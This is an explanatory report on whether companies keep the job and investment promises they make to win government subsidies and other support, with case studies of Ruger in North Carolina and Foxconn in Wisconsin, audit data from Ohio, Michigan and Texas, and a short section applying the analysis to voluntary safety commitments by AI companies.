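# What Predicts Whether Companies Keep the Promises They Make to Win Government Support

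## What companies promise governments and what they get in return

Governments often give companies something valuable in exchange for a promise. A state pays part of the cost of a new factory, and the company promises to hire a certain number of people. A competition authority lets two firms merge if they agree to keep supplying their rivals. A ministry shelves a draft regulation, and the industry agrees to do much of what the regulation would have required. Companies frequently fall short of their promises. In a large sample of subsidies that US states awarded to listed companies between 2004 and 2015, 63% met their job targets, which are the numbers of jobs that companies promise to create or retain by a set date.

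The best-documented form of this exchange is the subsidy deal, in which a government gives a named company money or tax relief in return for promised jobs, pay or investment. Very large deals are called megadeals, though the threshold varies by source, and most deals are smaller. One well-documented smaller deal involved the gun maker Sturm, Ruger & Company. In 2013 the company was planning its first major expansion in more than 25 years and chose Mayodan, a town in Rockingham County, North Carolina.

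### A gun factory in Mayodan

Ruger and North Carolina bargained for nearly five months. By March 2013 a consultant for Ruger had picked out a former textile building in Mayodan and asked about local machinists and labour unions, according to Associated Press' *NC raised Ruger jobs offer as gun maker held out* (2013), which drew on state records. In July Ruger told investors that it was targeting Mayodan. The same day, the executive leading its search wrote to the state's commerce secretary that the choice still depended on state and local incentive agreements. State officials estimated South Carolina's rival offer at about $20 million and Texas's at about $7 million, and they raised their own offer three times. The final package could bring Ruger $13.7 million from the state, or $15.5 million with contributions from the town and county.

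Ruger had good reason to keep the outcome in doubt. The main part of the offer was a Job Development Investment Grant, which state law allows North Carolina to award only if it needs the grant to win the jobs.

An applicant for North Carolina's Job Development Investment Grant pays a non-refundable fee of $1,000 to $10,000 and submits financial statements from a certified accountant, projections of hiring, wages and investment, and information on the competition for the project. According to the state Department of Commerce's *Job Development Investment Grant 2025 Annual Report*, staff then run an economic model to estimate whether the project will bring in more tax than the incentives cost. The Economic Investment Committee, whose five members include the state's secretaries of commerce and revenue, considers the results in closed session and proposes terms. Once the company accepts the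 terms in writing and commits to the site, the committee awards the grant at an open meeting and the two sides sign a contract.

Governor Pat McCrory announced the Ruger deal on 13 August 2013. Ruger promised more than 450 jobs by the end of 2017 and over $26 million of investment, with average pay above $45,000 in a county where the average wage was $33,007 (North Carolina Department of Commerce, 2013). In return, Ruger could receive up to twelve yearly grants, each worth 75% of the state income tax withheld from the new workers' pay, up to a total of $9.46 million if it created 473 jobs. The state was in effect returning part of the tax from the new jobs, so it would have paid nothing under this grant if the factory had never opened.

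The contract has to be more exact than a press release. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Community economic development agreement* requires it to state, among other things, how many people the company will hire, the number and location of the jobs that count towards the grant, how long the grant lasts, and how new employees will be counted.

By 1 March each year, the company reports on the previous year. The Department of Revenue certifies the tax withheld, and the committee approves any payment. For 2024, the state certified 452 new jobs at Ruger, at an average wage of $66,626, and paid the company $869,240. That is 21 fewer than the 473 jobs announced, but it does not necessarily count as a miss, because the committee often sets the binding minimum 10% below the company's target. In Ruger's case, that minimum would be 426.

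In 2020, Credit Karma, a credit-monitoring company, pledged to create 400 jobs in Charlotte and invest $13.2 million. It went on to invest $60.3 million but hired only 254 people (Business North Carolina, 2026). Its head of corporate accounting wrote to the state that revenue had grown less than the company expected. The state withheld its payment to the company for the year.

*Treatment of Defaults Under Community Economic Development Agreements Governing JDIG Grants*, a public document from the North Carolina Economic Investment Committee, gives the formula for such decisions. A company's score is a weighted average of 70% for jobs, 20% for wages and 10% for investment, or 80% for jobs and 20% for wages if no investment requirement applies yet. A company that misses a requirement but scores at least 80% gets a proportionate payment, while one that scores below 80% gets nothing for that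 year. Credit Karma would score about 74% if it were measured against the full 400 jobs and given full marks for wages and investment.

Deals also change before they end. A North Carolina company that misses its target in the last year of its hiring period can ask for up to 24 more months, and the committee generally agrees if the company can explain how it will catch up. Travis County, Texas (2022) listed eight deals, three of which had amended job or investment terms. The county extended a job deadline for the developer Simon Properties, which then met the target a year before the new deadline. It also adjusted the investment requirements for the broker Charles Schwab. A count of kept promises can therefore include companies that missed their original target but met an amended one.

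A deal ends when its term runs out, or earlier if it is terminated or the company withdraws. Of the 426 grants of this kind that North Carolina had announced by mid-2024, the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Economic Development Grant Report* (2024) lists 50 as having run to the end, 173 as still active, 187 as terminated and 16 as withdrawn by the companies. Ruger's grant was still paying out in 2025.

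### What a promise can win

Governments can offer companies cash after they hire, but tax relief is more common. In 2020, Travis County agreed to refund 70 to 80% of its operating property tax on Tesla's new plant for twenty years, in return for a promise of 5,001 jobs by the end of 2023. Other kinds of support cost the government little or nothing, and companies make different kinds of promises to win them.

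| Support | What the company usually promises | What the government can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Jobs, wages and investment at a named site | Withhold the next payment or demand money back |
| Tax credit or rebate | The same, often with local hiring or purchasing | Cancel the remaining relief or recover past relief |
| Merger approval | Sale of part of the business, continued supply to rivals, sometimes prices or jobs | Seek fines or a court order; undoing a completed merger is hard |
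| Official endorsement | Good conduct, for instance on safety, privacy or pollution | Withdraw the endorsement |
| Decision not to regulate | Roughly the conduct that a regulation would have required | Regulate after all |

Companies that want a government's endorsement or hope to avoid regulation usually offer a voluntary pledge, a public promise by a company or industry that carries no legal penalty of its own. If a company breaks the pledge, the government can criticize it or impose the rule it had held back, but passing the rule takes time and votes.

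### Getting the money back, and asking what it bought

A clawback is a clause that lets the government recover support already paid if the company misses its promise. Good Jobs First's *Key Reforms*, a guide from a US group that monitors subsidies, gives the example of a proportional clause, under which a company that falls 10% short of its goal repays 10% of the subsidy. Under pay-for-performance, the government releases support only after the company has shown the promised result. In City of Austin's *Economic Development Agreement Payments*, for instance, the city withholds every payment until it has verified compliance. Pay-for-performance leaves the money with the government during a dispute, so the company has to show that it delivered, rather than the government having to recover what it paid. A government can use both. One North Carolina programme pays only for jobs that already exist,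 yet by mid-2024 the state had also clawed back $4.5 million of the $537 million it had paid out.

Neither device shows whether the support achieved anything, because a company can fully keep its promise with jobs it would have created anyway. Additionality is the part of the promised result that would not have happened without the support, and in Ruger's case it is doubtful. The company had outgrown its plants in Arizona and New Hampshire, it wanted a state that welcomed gun makers, and its consultant had found the building by March. But the state's own negotiator thought Texas would win a bidding war, and South Carolina was offering more money. Officials could not know what Ruger would do without the grant, and Ruger gained from their uncertainty.

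A company can also comply formally, by doing what the contract says, without complying substantively, by achieving what the promise was for. If it fills a new plant by transferring workers from an old one in the same state, the new plant's payroll can match the contract even though the state has gained no jobs. North Carolina guards against this by counting only a net increase in the company's statewide employment. The committee can make an exception and count a single division, but the contract must then bar the company from moving existing jobs into the project.

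### Four features of a promise

A promise is specific to the extent that it sets a quantity, baseline, deadline and responsible party, so that two observers would agree on whether the company kept it. The draft contract in the City of Austin's *Economic Development Agreement* with the manufacturer HID Global called for at least 276 new full-time jobs at a particular site by 31 December 2015. Samsung promised Travis County a "good faith effort" to buy from historically underutilised businesses, and observers could reasonably disagree about whether it made one.

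Verification is a check of the outcome by someone other than the company that made the promise. North Carolina's revenue department does some of this checking using tax records. Austin began using independent reviewers after a council resolution in 2007.

Penalties are what the company loses if it breaks the promise and the government acts: a withheld payment, a repayment, or a fine. Public salience is how much attention the press and public give the promise and its outcome. The promise and the outcome can get very different amounts of attention. For example, a governor announced Ruger's promised jobs, while the certified count for 2024 appears in one row of an appendix.

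### When keeping a promise pays

These features matter because they change what a broken promise costs. A company that follows its interest keeps a promise when

C < p × q × F + L

Here C is the net cost of keeping the promise, which is what the company spends on keeping it minus what it earns from doing so. p is the chance that someone finds a breach, q is the chance that the government punishes a breach once found, and F is the penalty in money, so p × q × F is the average penalty the company should expect. L is the value of the future support and reputation that the company would lose. It isn't multiplied by p or q because customers and other governments can react to a breach that no official ever punishes. They can react only if they hear of the breach, so L is best read as an average that already allows for the chance that they never will.

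Suppose a hypothetical company would spend $2 million net to keep a promise. If p is 0.8, q is 0.5 and F is $3 million, the expected penalty for breaking it is $1.2 million. The company would also lose $1 million in reputation and future support, so a breach would cost $2.2 million and the company keeps its promise. If q is halved because officials often forgive breaches, a breach under the same contract would cost $1.6 million, and the company breaks its promise.

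Verification and specificity both raise p. Specificity also raises q, since officials will hesitate to punish a breach that the company can plausibly deny. Public salience raises L, and probably q, because officials find it more embarrassing to forgive a breach when the public is watching.

But C may matter more than any of these, and it can be negative. Ruger's 2024 payment came to about $1,900 per job, less than 3% of the average wage at the plant. A sum that size can tip a close decision, but it can't make a company employ people it has no use for. Ruger was short of capacity and wanted the workers, so it would probably have kept most of its promise with no penalty. L was not zero, since the state later offered Ruger a further $150,000 for an expansion in Mayodan, again with no money upfront, according to Area Development's *Sturm, Ruger & Company Expands Mayodan, North Carolina, Manufacturing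 Complex*. This is awkward for governments, because the promises companies are most likely to keep will often be the ones with the least additionality.

The rule applies to companies that can choose whether to keep their promises, and some cannot. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Study of the factors that have contributed to the termination* (2016) reports that 79 of the 211 grants the state awarded from 2003 to 2015 had been terminated by the end of 2015. In 33 of those cases (42%), the company blamed the economy. These were the companies' own answers to an open question, and a recession is a more comfortable explanation than a change of plan. But the timing supports them, since 65% of the terminations came between 2010 and 2013, when the state was processing results from the worst years of the downturn. The chance that a company will be unable to keep its promise should therefore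 be estimated separately from the inequality.

The rule also leaves out managers who keep promises at a loss because they think they should, and staff who make promises harder to break by objecting, leaking or leaving. Either group can cause a company to keep a promise that it would break if it considered only its financial interest.

### Safety promises by AI companies

The safety commitments of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are promises of the same kind. Such a company may publish a safety framework, which sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a risk threshold, or it may sign a pledge alongside political leaders. In return it can hope for official endorsement and lighter regulation. When six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, Duball's *White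 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the US would stick to self-regulation. The inequality applies here too, but its terms are harder to estimate. A voluntary safety pledge puts no fixed sum at stake, so the government has no yearly payment to withhold, and L has to make up for most of what F contributes in a subsidy deal. The outcomes are also hard to observe. Ruger's workers appear in tax records that the state already holds, whereas the evidence of how carefully an AI company tested a model is mostly in the company's own files, and a disaster that good precautions prevented leaves no record.

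## Writing down the promise so that its keeping can be checked

Whether a company kept its promise depends on which version of the promise one checks. The company may have stated it in a press release, an application, a contract and an amendment, with different numbers in each. The first step is to copy out the original wording, with its date, before looking at any results. In a subsidy deal the contract is binding, but the announcement is worth copying too, because voters heard that version.

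Then record six things about the promise:

1. The quantity, and whether it is a minimum, a forecast or a ceiling. A company that promises "up to 500 jobs" has set no minimum at all.
2. The baseline, meaning the level the company starts from, together with what counts as one unit (a full-time job above a certain wage, for instance).
3. The deadline, with any yearly targets along the way.
4. Who must act, down to the legal entity, since another company's results may not count.
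5. The exceptions, such as a tolerance for small shortfalls or a period in which no repayment is due.
6. Who may change the terms, and whether they have to tell the public.

If the wording leaves one of these open, the entry is "not stated" rather than a guess. Once the results are known, the promise gets one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company met the terms by the deadline |
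| Missed | The deadline passed, the terms stood, and the company fell short |
| Amended | The parties changed the terms before the deadline |
| Withdrawn | The company openly gave up the promise |
| Disappeared without report | The deadline passed and nobody published a result, as has happened with some corporate emissions targets |
| Not yet due | The deadline is still ahead |

Amended promises are the hardest to track, both in subsidy deals and in the safety frameworks that some AI companies have rewritten. Each one needs two entries, one for the old terms and one for the new, so that the original promise is still counted.

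### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In early 2017 Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer best known for making Apple's iPhone, announced plans to build a factory in the United States, and several states bid for it. According to Smathers's *Outfoxed or Conning Ourselves?*, the company agreed in principle to invest around $10 billion in Wisconsin and create at least 3,000 jobs to start. It also said it could bring up to 13,000 jobs, and that number went into the contract it signed in November 2017 with the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), the state's development agency. In return, Foxconn could earn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits over 15 years.

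*Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2018), by the state's nonpartisan Legislative Audit Bureau, sets out the original terms. In April 2021 Foxconn and the agency replaced them with a much smaller contract. *Gov. Evers* (2021), a press release from the governor carried by WisPolitics, and Cushman's *How Much Smaller is the New Contract Between Wisconsin and Foxconn?* (2021) describe the new version. The two versions compare as follows on the checklist.

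| | Contract of November 2017 | Amendment of April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Up to 13,000 jobs and up to $10 billion of investment; a minimum of 260 jobs in 2018, rising to 10,400 from 2027 | 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment; a minimum of 481 jobs in 2020, rising to 1,163 from 2024 |
| Baseline | New full-time jobs in Wisconsin, paying at least $30,000 and tied to a display factory | New full-time jobs in Wisconsin, at an average wage of $53,875, making anything |
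| Deadline | Yearly minimums to the end of 2032 | End of 2025 |
| Who must act | Three named Foxconn companies | Four |
| Exceptions | Unearned job credits carry forward; no repayment for jobs lost in the first five years | 80% of the year's job target is enough to earn credits |
| Who may change the terms | The agency and Foxconn, by agreement | The same |

The first contract used the words "up to", so it did not oblige Foxconn to reach the figures in the headlines. Foxconn could have collected every available job credit by employing 10,400 workers, provided that their pay averaged $69,900, and every investment credit by investing $9 billion.

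Foxconn fell far short of its job and investment forecasts. At the end of 2018 it had 178 of the 260 jobs it needed for its first credits, according to *Foxconn's missed job creation target is credit negative for Mount Pleasant, Racine* (2019), a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's. By the end of 2019 it had 281 eligible jobs, against a minimum of 520 and the 2,080 forecast in its application, according to the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC, 2020). WEDC put its investment at roughly $300 million, against a forecast of $3.3 billion.

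Even a contract this detailed did not prevent disputes over these counts. Foxconn had reported 688 employees for 2019. According to the Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2020), an accounting firm checked a sample of 93 of them and found that 25 had used their badges to enter a Foxconn building on fewer than five days that year. The agency also wrongly left out 18 jobs because the employees lived too far from Wisconsin, although state law counts jobs by where the employee works. WUWM reported that Foxconn's lawyer insisted the company had hired more than 520 full-time workers and invested $750 million.

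In the end the agency refused the credits without having to settle the headcount. The contract defined the project as a "Generation 10.5" factory for liquid-crystal displays, the screens in televisions and computer monitors. Foxconn had not started to build one and acknowledged that it had no plans to.

Foxconn did better under the amendment. The agency counted 768 eligible jobs at the end of 2021, against a minimum of 747, according to the Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2022). WEDC (2025) announced that it had verified 1,242 jobs and nearly $717 million of investment by the end of 2024. It also announced a second amendment, which raised the target to 2,616 jobs and $1.2 billion of investment by the end of 2029, and the maximum credits to $96 million.

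| Version scored | Required | Actual | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 contract, minimum for 2018 | 260 jobs | 178 | Missed |
| 2017 contract, minimum for 2019 | 520 jobs | 281 | Missed |
| 2017 contract, minimum for 2024 | 7,800 jobs | 1,242 | Amended |
| 2021 amendment, minimum for 2021 | 747 jobs | 768 | Kept |
| 2021 amendment, minimum for 2024 | 1,163 jobs | 1,242 | Kept |
| 2021 amendment, investment by end of 2025 | $672 million | $717 million by end of 2024 | Kept |
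| 2021 amendment, full job target for end of 2025 | 1,454 jobs | 1,242 at end of 2024 | Amended |
| 2025 amendment, target for end of 2029 | 2,616 jobs | 1,242 at end of 2024 | Not yet due |

Whether Foxconn kept its promise depends on which version of the promise is checked. It beat its minimum in 2021 and 2024, but after seven years it had delivered less than a tenth of the 13,000 jobs. The answer can also differ within one version, because the 2021 minimum of 747 jobs was 80% of a target of about 934, which Foxconn missed. The agency announced the second amendment five weeks before the deadline for the 1,454 jobs, when Foxconn's last verified count was 212 short. *Foxconn Claims It Will Add 700 Jobs in Wisconsin* (Schulz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company planned to add about 700 jobs by mid-2027 to a workforce of more than 1,000. The architect who filed the plans called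 the 700 an estimate, so it should be recorded as a forecast.

### What Wisconsin saved and what its local governments had spent

The first contract offered up to $221.5 million in credits for 2018 and 2019 combined. Wisconsin paid none of it, because payment depended on results.

The governor's office claimed that the 2021 amendment saved $2.77 billion. That figure is the difference between the maximum payout under the original contract, $2.85 billion, and the maximum under the amendment, $80 million, but Foxconn was far from earning the original maximum. Given what Foxconn actually built, the state would have owed nothing under the original contract. Under the amended terms, the company had earned $62.9 million by the end of 2024. The amendment still had some value to the state because it ended a liability that could have run until 2032 and a dispute that might have gone to court. But most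 of the state's protection came from the way the original contract timed its payments.

The local governments had no such protection for what they spent preparing the site. Mount Pleasant, the village where Foxconn built, and Racine County had agreed to pay upfront for land and infrastructure, regardless of how many people the company hired. At the end of 2018 they owed a combined $350.2 million, according to Ehlers' *Annual Tax Incremental District Report* (2025). Urban Milwaukee's *Local Costs for Foxconn Cut By 2%* put the village's annual budget at just over $15 million and the state's spending on roads for the project at $164 million. By October 2021 the village had spent more than $300 million, WPR reported in *State, local officials stand by Foxconn*.

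The village and county had a separate agreement with Foxconn, which the state's amendment left unchanged. Foxconn advanced $60 million. It also promised that its campus would add at least $1.4 billion to the local tax base by January 2023, and that it would pay the tax on any shortfall, as Racine County explains. Foxconn missed the valuation target, and at the start of 2025 its part of the district had added only about $410 million. It kept its promise to pay, covering the tax difference with $14.3 million in 2024. Foxconn also lost a $100 million local grant because the grant depended on the job targets in the original state contract, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Answers to Submitted Public Questions* (2022).

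Anyone who looked only at the district's total would have reached a different verdict. Its added value had passed $1.7 billion by January 2025, well above the promised figure, but three-quarters of that lay outside Foxconn's area. Much of it came from Microsoft, which began buying land there for data centres in 2023, including land that the village had pledged to Foxconn. Microsoft's payments also helped reduce the local debt to $245.8 million by the end of 2024. The village may end up better off, but that would be little evidence of whether Foxconn kept its word, so the record has to name the company that must act.

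### Amendments nobody announced

Unlike Foxconn's amendments, most do not make the news. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found this when they studied the Texas Enterprise Fund, a state programme that has given companies cash for promised jobs and investment since 2003. By the start of 2019, it had provided more than $600 million to companies that promised over 94,000 jobs. The researchers filed public records requests for the companies' applications and agreements to see what each had promised.

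Texas law lets companies challenge such requests, and 42 of the 165 recipients did, the researchers wrote in The Conversation. The governor's office eventually supplied a full list of the 46 companies (28%) whose contracts had changed. It had announced none of the changes. Most of the amended contracts the researchers obtained reduced the number of jobs required. Governing's *Corporate Tax Deals May Be Public, But What Happens Next Is Often Secret* adds that many of the changes came just before the state could have clawed money back. It also describes a 2016 New York audit that found officials regularly lowered job requirements for companies that were about to miss them.

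Companies that had renegotiated were almost twice as likely to contest disclosure. As the researchers say, this is consistent with companies using records law to hide broken promises. But it doesn't establish that motive, because a large company with a busy legal department might be quicker both to renegotiate and to fight a records request. The count of 46 is more reliable because it came from the state's own list.

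An amendment can be a fair bargain or a favour, so the record should show what the government got in return. In 2013 SpaceX promised 300 jobs at a launch site near Brownsville for a $2.3 million grant. Four years later the two sides halved both the jobs and the grant, and at the time of the study the fund had paid nothing. Texas lost jobs it had hoped for but did not overpay. The bank Comerica had received $3.5 million in 2007 to move its headquarters to Dallas and create 200 jobs. In 2012 the state let it count 15 of its existing executives, including the chief executive, towards its job and wage targets if they moved to Texas. The job target stayed at 200 but became easier to meet, a change that comparing the totals before and after would not have revealed.

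### Do companies keep specific promises more often?

The inequality implies that they should, but this is hard to test. Measuring how often companies keep vague promises requires someone to decide whether each one was kept, and observers disagree about vague ones. A study that scores only measurable promises will leave them out. A direct test would take similar promises from similar companies, have independent readers rate how exact each one was, and judge the results by something that doesn't depend on the wording, such as total employment.

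The nearest well-known study, *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016), measured difficulty rather than specificity. It found that companies with harder targets for cutting carbon emissions completed a larger share of them. This gives some reason to doubt that ambitious promises are the first to fail, although companies with the money and plans to cut emissions may have been more willing to set hard targets. The study provides little evidence about specificity, because the share of a target completed can be calculated only if the target has a number in it.

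The same selection problem would affect any comparison of specific and vague promises. A company that already knows it will hire 300 people can promise 300 at no risk, while one that is unsure will prefer to promise "significant employment". Specific promises will then be kept more often even if writing down the number has no effect on hiring.

Foxconn's 2021 amendment is an extreme case. It was signed in April 2021, and its first requirement was that Foxconn have had 481 jobs at the end of 2020. The requirement was exact and the state verified it, but it could not have caused any hiring because the date had already passed. Foxconn had 579 jobs at the end of 2020, and these, with $266 million of investment, earned it $28.8 million in credits, nearly half of all the credits it had earned by the end of 2024.

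A forecaster can get some idea of what a company already planned to do when it made a promise by checking its statements to investors, building permits and recent hiring from that time. If the promised number is no higher than the company had planned, its precision is good evidence that the company will deliver, but not that it will do so because of the promise.

Specific targets also carry a risk, because a company can meet the number without achieving the target's purpose. Comerica's relocated executives counted towards a target meant to measure job creation. In Wisconsin, the 2021 amendment dropped any requirement about what Foxconn should make. That October, Gordon Hintz, a state legislator on the agency's board, was still asking what was happening at the site.

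The first contract had guarded against this by writing the purpose into the definition of the project, and the clause probably saved the state money. By the end of 2019 Foxconn had made $202.4 million of investments that might otherwise have qualified, and at the maximum rate of 15% those could have earned the company about $30 million. But the clause also tied a 15-year deal to one kind of factory, which Foxconn dropped within a few years. If the state had enforced it to the end, the workers who now make AI servers in Mount Pleasant would not have counted under the contract.

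A drafter can avoid some of this by stating the purpose separately from the product and adding a second measure for the purpose. If the purpose is new work for local people, the contract can adopt North Carolina's net-increase rule and also exclude staff who transfer from other states. Someone scoring an existing promise can write its purpose beside the number before the results arrive, then judge formal and substantive compliance separately. Comerica's amended target could count as formally kept, but the 15 executives should not count toward substantive compliance.

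## How often subsidy promises are kept, and by which companies

Once the promise is written down, a forecaster can look up how often companies have kept similar ones. That share is the starting rate, the estimated probability that the promise will be kept before considering the specific company or deal. Published rates for American subsidy deals range from 3% to 63%. Some of that gap reflects real differences between deals, but much of it comes from differences in what people chose to count.

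### Ordinary subsidies to listed companies

Dong, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *When do firms deliver on the jobs they promise*, collected the promised and actual job numbers for 1,964 subsidies. Twenty states awarded these subsidies to 696 listed companies between 2004 and 2015, through 70 programmes. State law required the programmes to publish their results, so individual companies could not opt out of disclosure. The median promise was 70 jobs, and fewer than 60 of the deals promised more than 1,000.

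The companies met 63% of the targets. The share ranged from 75% for subsidies awarded in 2004 to 55% for those awarded in 2007, perhaps because the 2007 recipients had to hire during the recession that followed. The share varied more by state than by year. Among states with more than ten subsidies in the sample, it was 31% in Kentucky and 100% in Maryland.

The researchers could find the exact number of jobs created for 1,058 of the subsidies. Some companies created several times what they had promised and others only a small fraction, but many finished just above 100% of the target, and fewer finished just below it. If companies hired only as many people as they needed, there would be about as many narrow misses as narrow successes. The bunching suggests that some companies hired a few extra people to reach the target. The same pattern could also appear if officials lowered targets to the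 level companies had reached, or if companies were generous about whom they counted.

### Which companies met their targets

The researchers then compared companies that had won subsidies from the same state in the same year, allowing for differences in industry, size and job target. If a company had several subsidies from one state in one year, they counted it as successful only if it met all of its targets. By that stricter count, 59% succeeded.

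| Characteristic at the time of the award | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|
| Donated to state politicians, and the governor was seeking re-election that year | 12.6 to 15 percentage points lower |
| Broke federal labour laws in the same state that year or in the two years before | 10.2 percentage points lower |
| Larger job target | Lower |
| More employees for its size | Lower |
| Higher profits relative to its assets | Higher |
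| Government issued a press release about the subsidy | Higher |
| Company issued a press release about the subsidy | Lower |

The largest gap is between political donors and other companies. Donors did no worse in years when the governor was not seeking re-election, and donations in other states made no difference. Dong and colleagues infer that governors facing re-election gave some subsidies to supporters with weak projects. Their data showed only the year of each award, so they could not tell whether the donation or the subsidy came first.

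Companies with labour violations were less likely to keep their promises, but only if the violations happened in the state that paid the subsidy. Other kinds of violation made no clear difference. Many subsidies require the new jobs to pay well, and the researchers argue that a company used to offering bad jobs has to spend more to comply. Another possible explanation is that a badly run local plant both breaks labour laws and fails to grow.

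The evidence that profitable companies deliver more often is weaker. Unlike the other predictors, profitability narrowly lost statistical significance when the researchers analyzed all the predictors together. The link still makes sense, because these subsidies were too small to pay for a project by themselves and profitable companies have more money of their own.

The press releases are more useful for predicting whether a company will keep its promise than for explaining why it does. Governments publicised about a quarter of the subsidies, probably the ones they expected to succeed. Companies publicised only 4%, and these tended to have larger targets, which are harder to meet. Independent news coverage had no clear association with whether companies kept their promises.

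Companies that met their targets were also more likely to win another subsidy within four years, from the same state or from others. The link was stronger in the same state, and it appeared only in the third and fourth years, when officials were more likely to know how the first deal had turned out. This is some evidence that a company loses future support (the L in the inequality) when it breaks a promise. The result held when the researchers allowed for growth in the number of sites the company had in the state, since a growing company might both meet its target and ask for more subsidies.

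These are all correlations, and the sample covers only 5.1% of the state subsidies that listed companies received in those years, and 20% of those with a known job target. The companies in the sample were more profitable, faster-growing and less indebted than subsidized listed companies as a whole, so the researchers regard 63% as a likely upper limit.

The sample is also of little use for judging megadeals. The largest award in the database the researchers started from, an $8.7 billion package for Boeing in 2013, had no job target, so the deal can't be counted as meeting or missing one. Boeing cut its workforce in Washington State within a few years, and legislators then tried and failed to add a target.

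### Ohio's stricter count

Ohio's record covers both private and listed companies, and its auditors apply a harder test. Under a 2021 law, they check every award whose term ended during the year. The Ohio Auditor of State's *Ohio Department of Development Economic Development Awards* (2025) found that companies had fallen short on 39 of 60 tax credits and loans, or 65%. The 2024 report of the same title found shortfalls on 36 of 67, or 54%. Across both years, companies fully complied on 41% of awards.

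An award fails this test if the company is below 100% of its target for either jobs or payroll. HumanIT Solutions reached 98% of its job target and 394% of its payroll target, but the auditors listed it as noncompliant. Of the 55 tax credits in the latest review, 21 had met the job target in full and another ten had reached at least 80% of it. If the threshold were 80%, as in Foxconn's 2021 amendment, 56% would have passed on jobs.

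But on 14 of the 55 credits, the company had created less than half the promised jobs, and two companies, the snack maker Surati and the online pharmacy Truepill, had reported none. These counts are uncertain. A spokesman for Truepill's current owner told Signal Ohio that the company had added more than 80 jobs around Cincinnati and would ask the state to correct its data. When the auditors checked 14 of the tax-credit reports against the paperwork behind them, only eight matched.

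The Ohio Auditor of State's *Report Shows Lack of Compliance Among Companies that Received State Loans* (2025) also examined how the state had responded to 92 tax credits that had fallen short in previous reviews. In 39 cases (42%), the state had not followed up or had taken incomplete corrective action. This share was 48% for failed credits that ended in 2021 and 29% for those that ended in 2023, which suggests some improvement. In many other cases, the state cut the credit's rate or shortened its term. It ended five of the 92 agreements with a clawback.

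Ohio's development department replied that companies must create jobs before they can claim a tax credit (Herald-Star, 2025). That is a good answer to the charge that Ohio paid for jobs that never existed, but it does not change how often companies kept their promises. The department's spokesman could not tell Signal Ohio what happens when a company creates only some of the promised jobs.

The reply also does not cover loans, which companies receive before they hire. The auditors found adequate action on one of 20 loans with earlier failures. Still, 17 of the borrowers were up to date with their repayments and two had paid off their loans. The state had forgiven the remaining loan, to the Village of Greenfield, where the project had created none of the promised jobs.

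### North Carolina's terminated grants

North Carolina's official record shows why a completion rate is hard to calculate while many deals are still running. Of the 426 grants announced, 187 (44%) were terminated and 50 (12%) ran to the end, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Economic Development Grant Report* (2024). Of the grants that were no longer active, 20% had been completed.

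The 20% completion rate is too low to use as a forecast because failures enter the record sooner than successes. A failing grant can end in its second year, while a successful one may need twelve years to finish. The same report lists 41% of the grants as still active. If all of those are completed, the completed share of all 426 grants will be 52%, and if none are, it will stay at 12%.

A company can lose its grant after creating some of the jobs it promised. Infosys, an Indian technology company, promised 2,000 jobs in North Carolina in 2017 and had created 562 by the end of 2023. It blamed remote work, and the state cancelled a grant worth up to $22.4 million, according to a local news report quoted by the John Locke Foundation, a group that opposes such incentives. A count of successful grants would list this one as a failure, even though Infosys created 28% of the promised jobs.

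### Michigan's front-page deals

The lowest published rates of kept promises come from the Mackinac Center, a Michigan research group that campaigns against business subsidies. Michigan Public's *Michigan's largest corporate subsidies create tiny fraction of promised jobs, report says* calls it libertarian-leaning. The centre's own news site, Michigan Capitol Confidential, describes its reporting as having a "free-market news perspective" in *Job subsidy deals have 91% failure rate*.

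Hohman (2024), in *Front Page Failures*, searched every edition of the Detroit Free Press from 2000 to 2020 for front-page stories about subsidised jobs. The 41 stories announced 123,060 jobs, and state reports showed that 10,889 (9%) were created. Companies delivered the announced number in six of the stories (15%) and no jobs in 21.

Some of the failures were complete. The online grocer Webvan never built the centre where it was going to employ 900 people. A film studio in Pontiac that was supposed to employ 3,500 opened and then shut down. But the 9% figure also depends on some questionable counting.

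The total counts some promises more than once. Four stories in 2009 and 2010 covered overlapping groups of battery and electric-vehicle projects, and together they account for 66,600 of the announced jobs. Hohman adds up all four announcements but counts the resulting jobs only once. Using only the largest of the four announcements, for 40,000 jobs, would raise the overall rate to 11%, and using only the first, for 6,600, would raise it to 17%.

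Another problem is that companies that stopped reporting often count as zero. Whirlpool promised 400 jobs and reported 552 in 2013, but its jobs count as zero because it agreed to give up its older tax credits in return for a new deal. Toyota promised 500, reported 360 in 2012 and then stopped claiming credits. With those jobs added and only the first battery story included, the rate would be 19%, twice the published figure but still far below what front-page readers would have expected.

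The newspaper's choice of stories also skews the sample toward large promises, which are more likely to make the front page. Many of these promises date from 2008 to 2010, when Michigan was losing jobs and officials were backing new industries. The sample is a reasonable guide to big announcements in hard times, but a poor guide to smaller projects such as a 70-job factory expansion.

### Megadeals

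*$1.8 Billion for 602 Jobs* (Hohman 2026) sets the threshold for a megadeal at $100 million. Governor Gretchen Whitmer's administration announced or negotiated eight megadeals between 2019 and 2024. Six promised a total of 20,595 new jobs and had produced 602, or 3%. The job total excludes the other two because one was meant to preserve existing jobs and the other was never finalised.

Fiat Chrysler made the largest promise, to create 6,433 jobs in Detroit and Warren. The state listed 3,850 jobs as created at one Detroit plant. Hohman leaves these out because the state cancelled the rest of the deal, but keeps the full 6,433 in the promised total. Including the 3,850 would raise the share of promised jobs that were created from 3% to 22%. The company's Detroit workforce grew by about 3,500 between 2018 and 2024, which is some reason to include them. But the state later listed the same jobs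 under a second programme as promised but not yet created, and eventually cancelled that agreement too.

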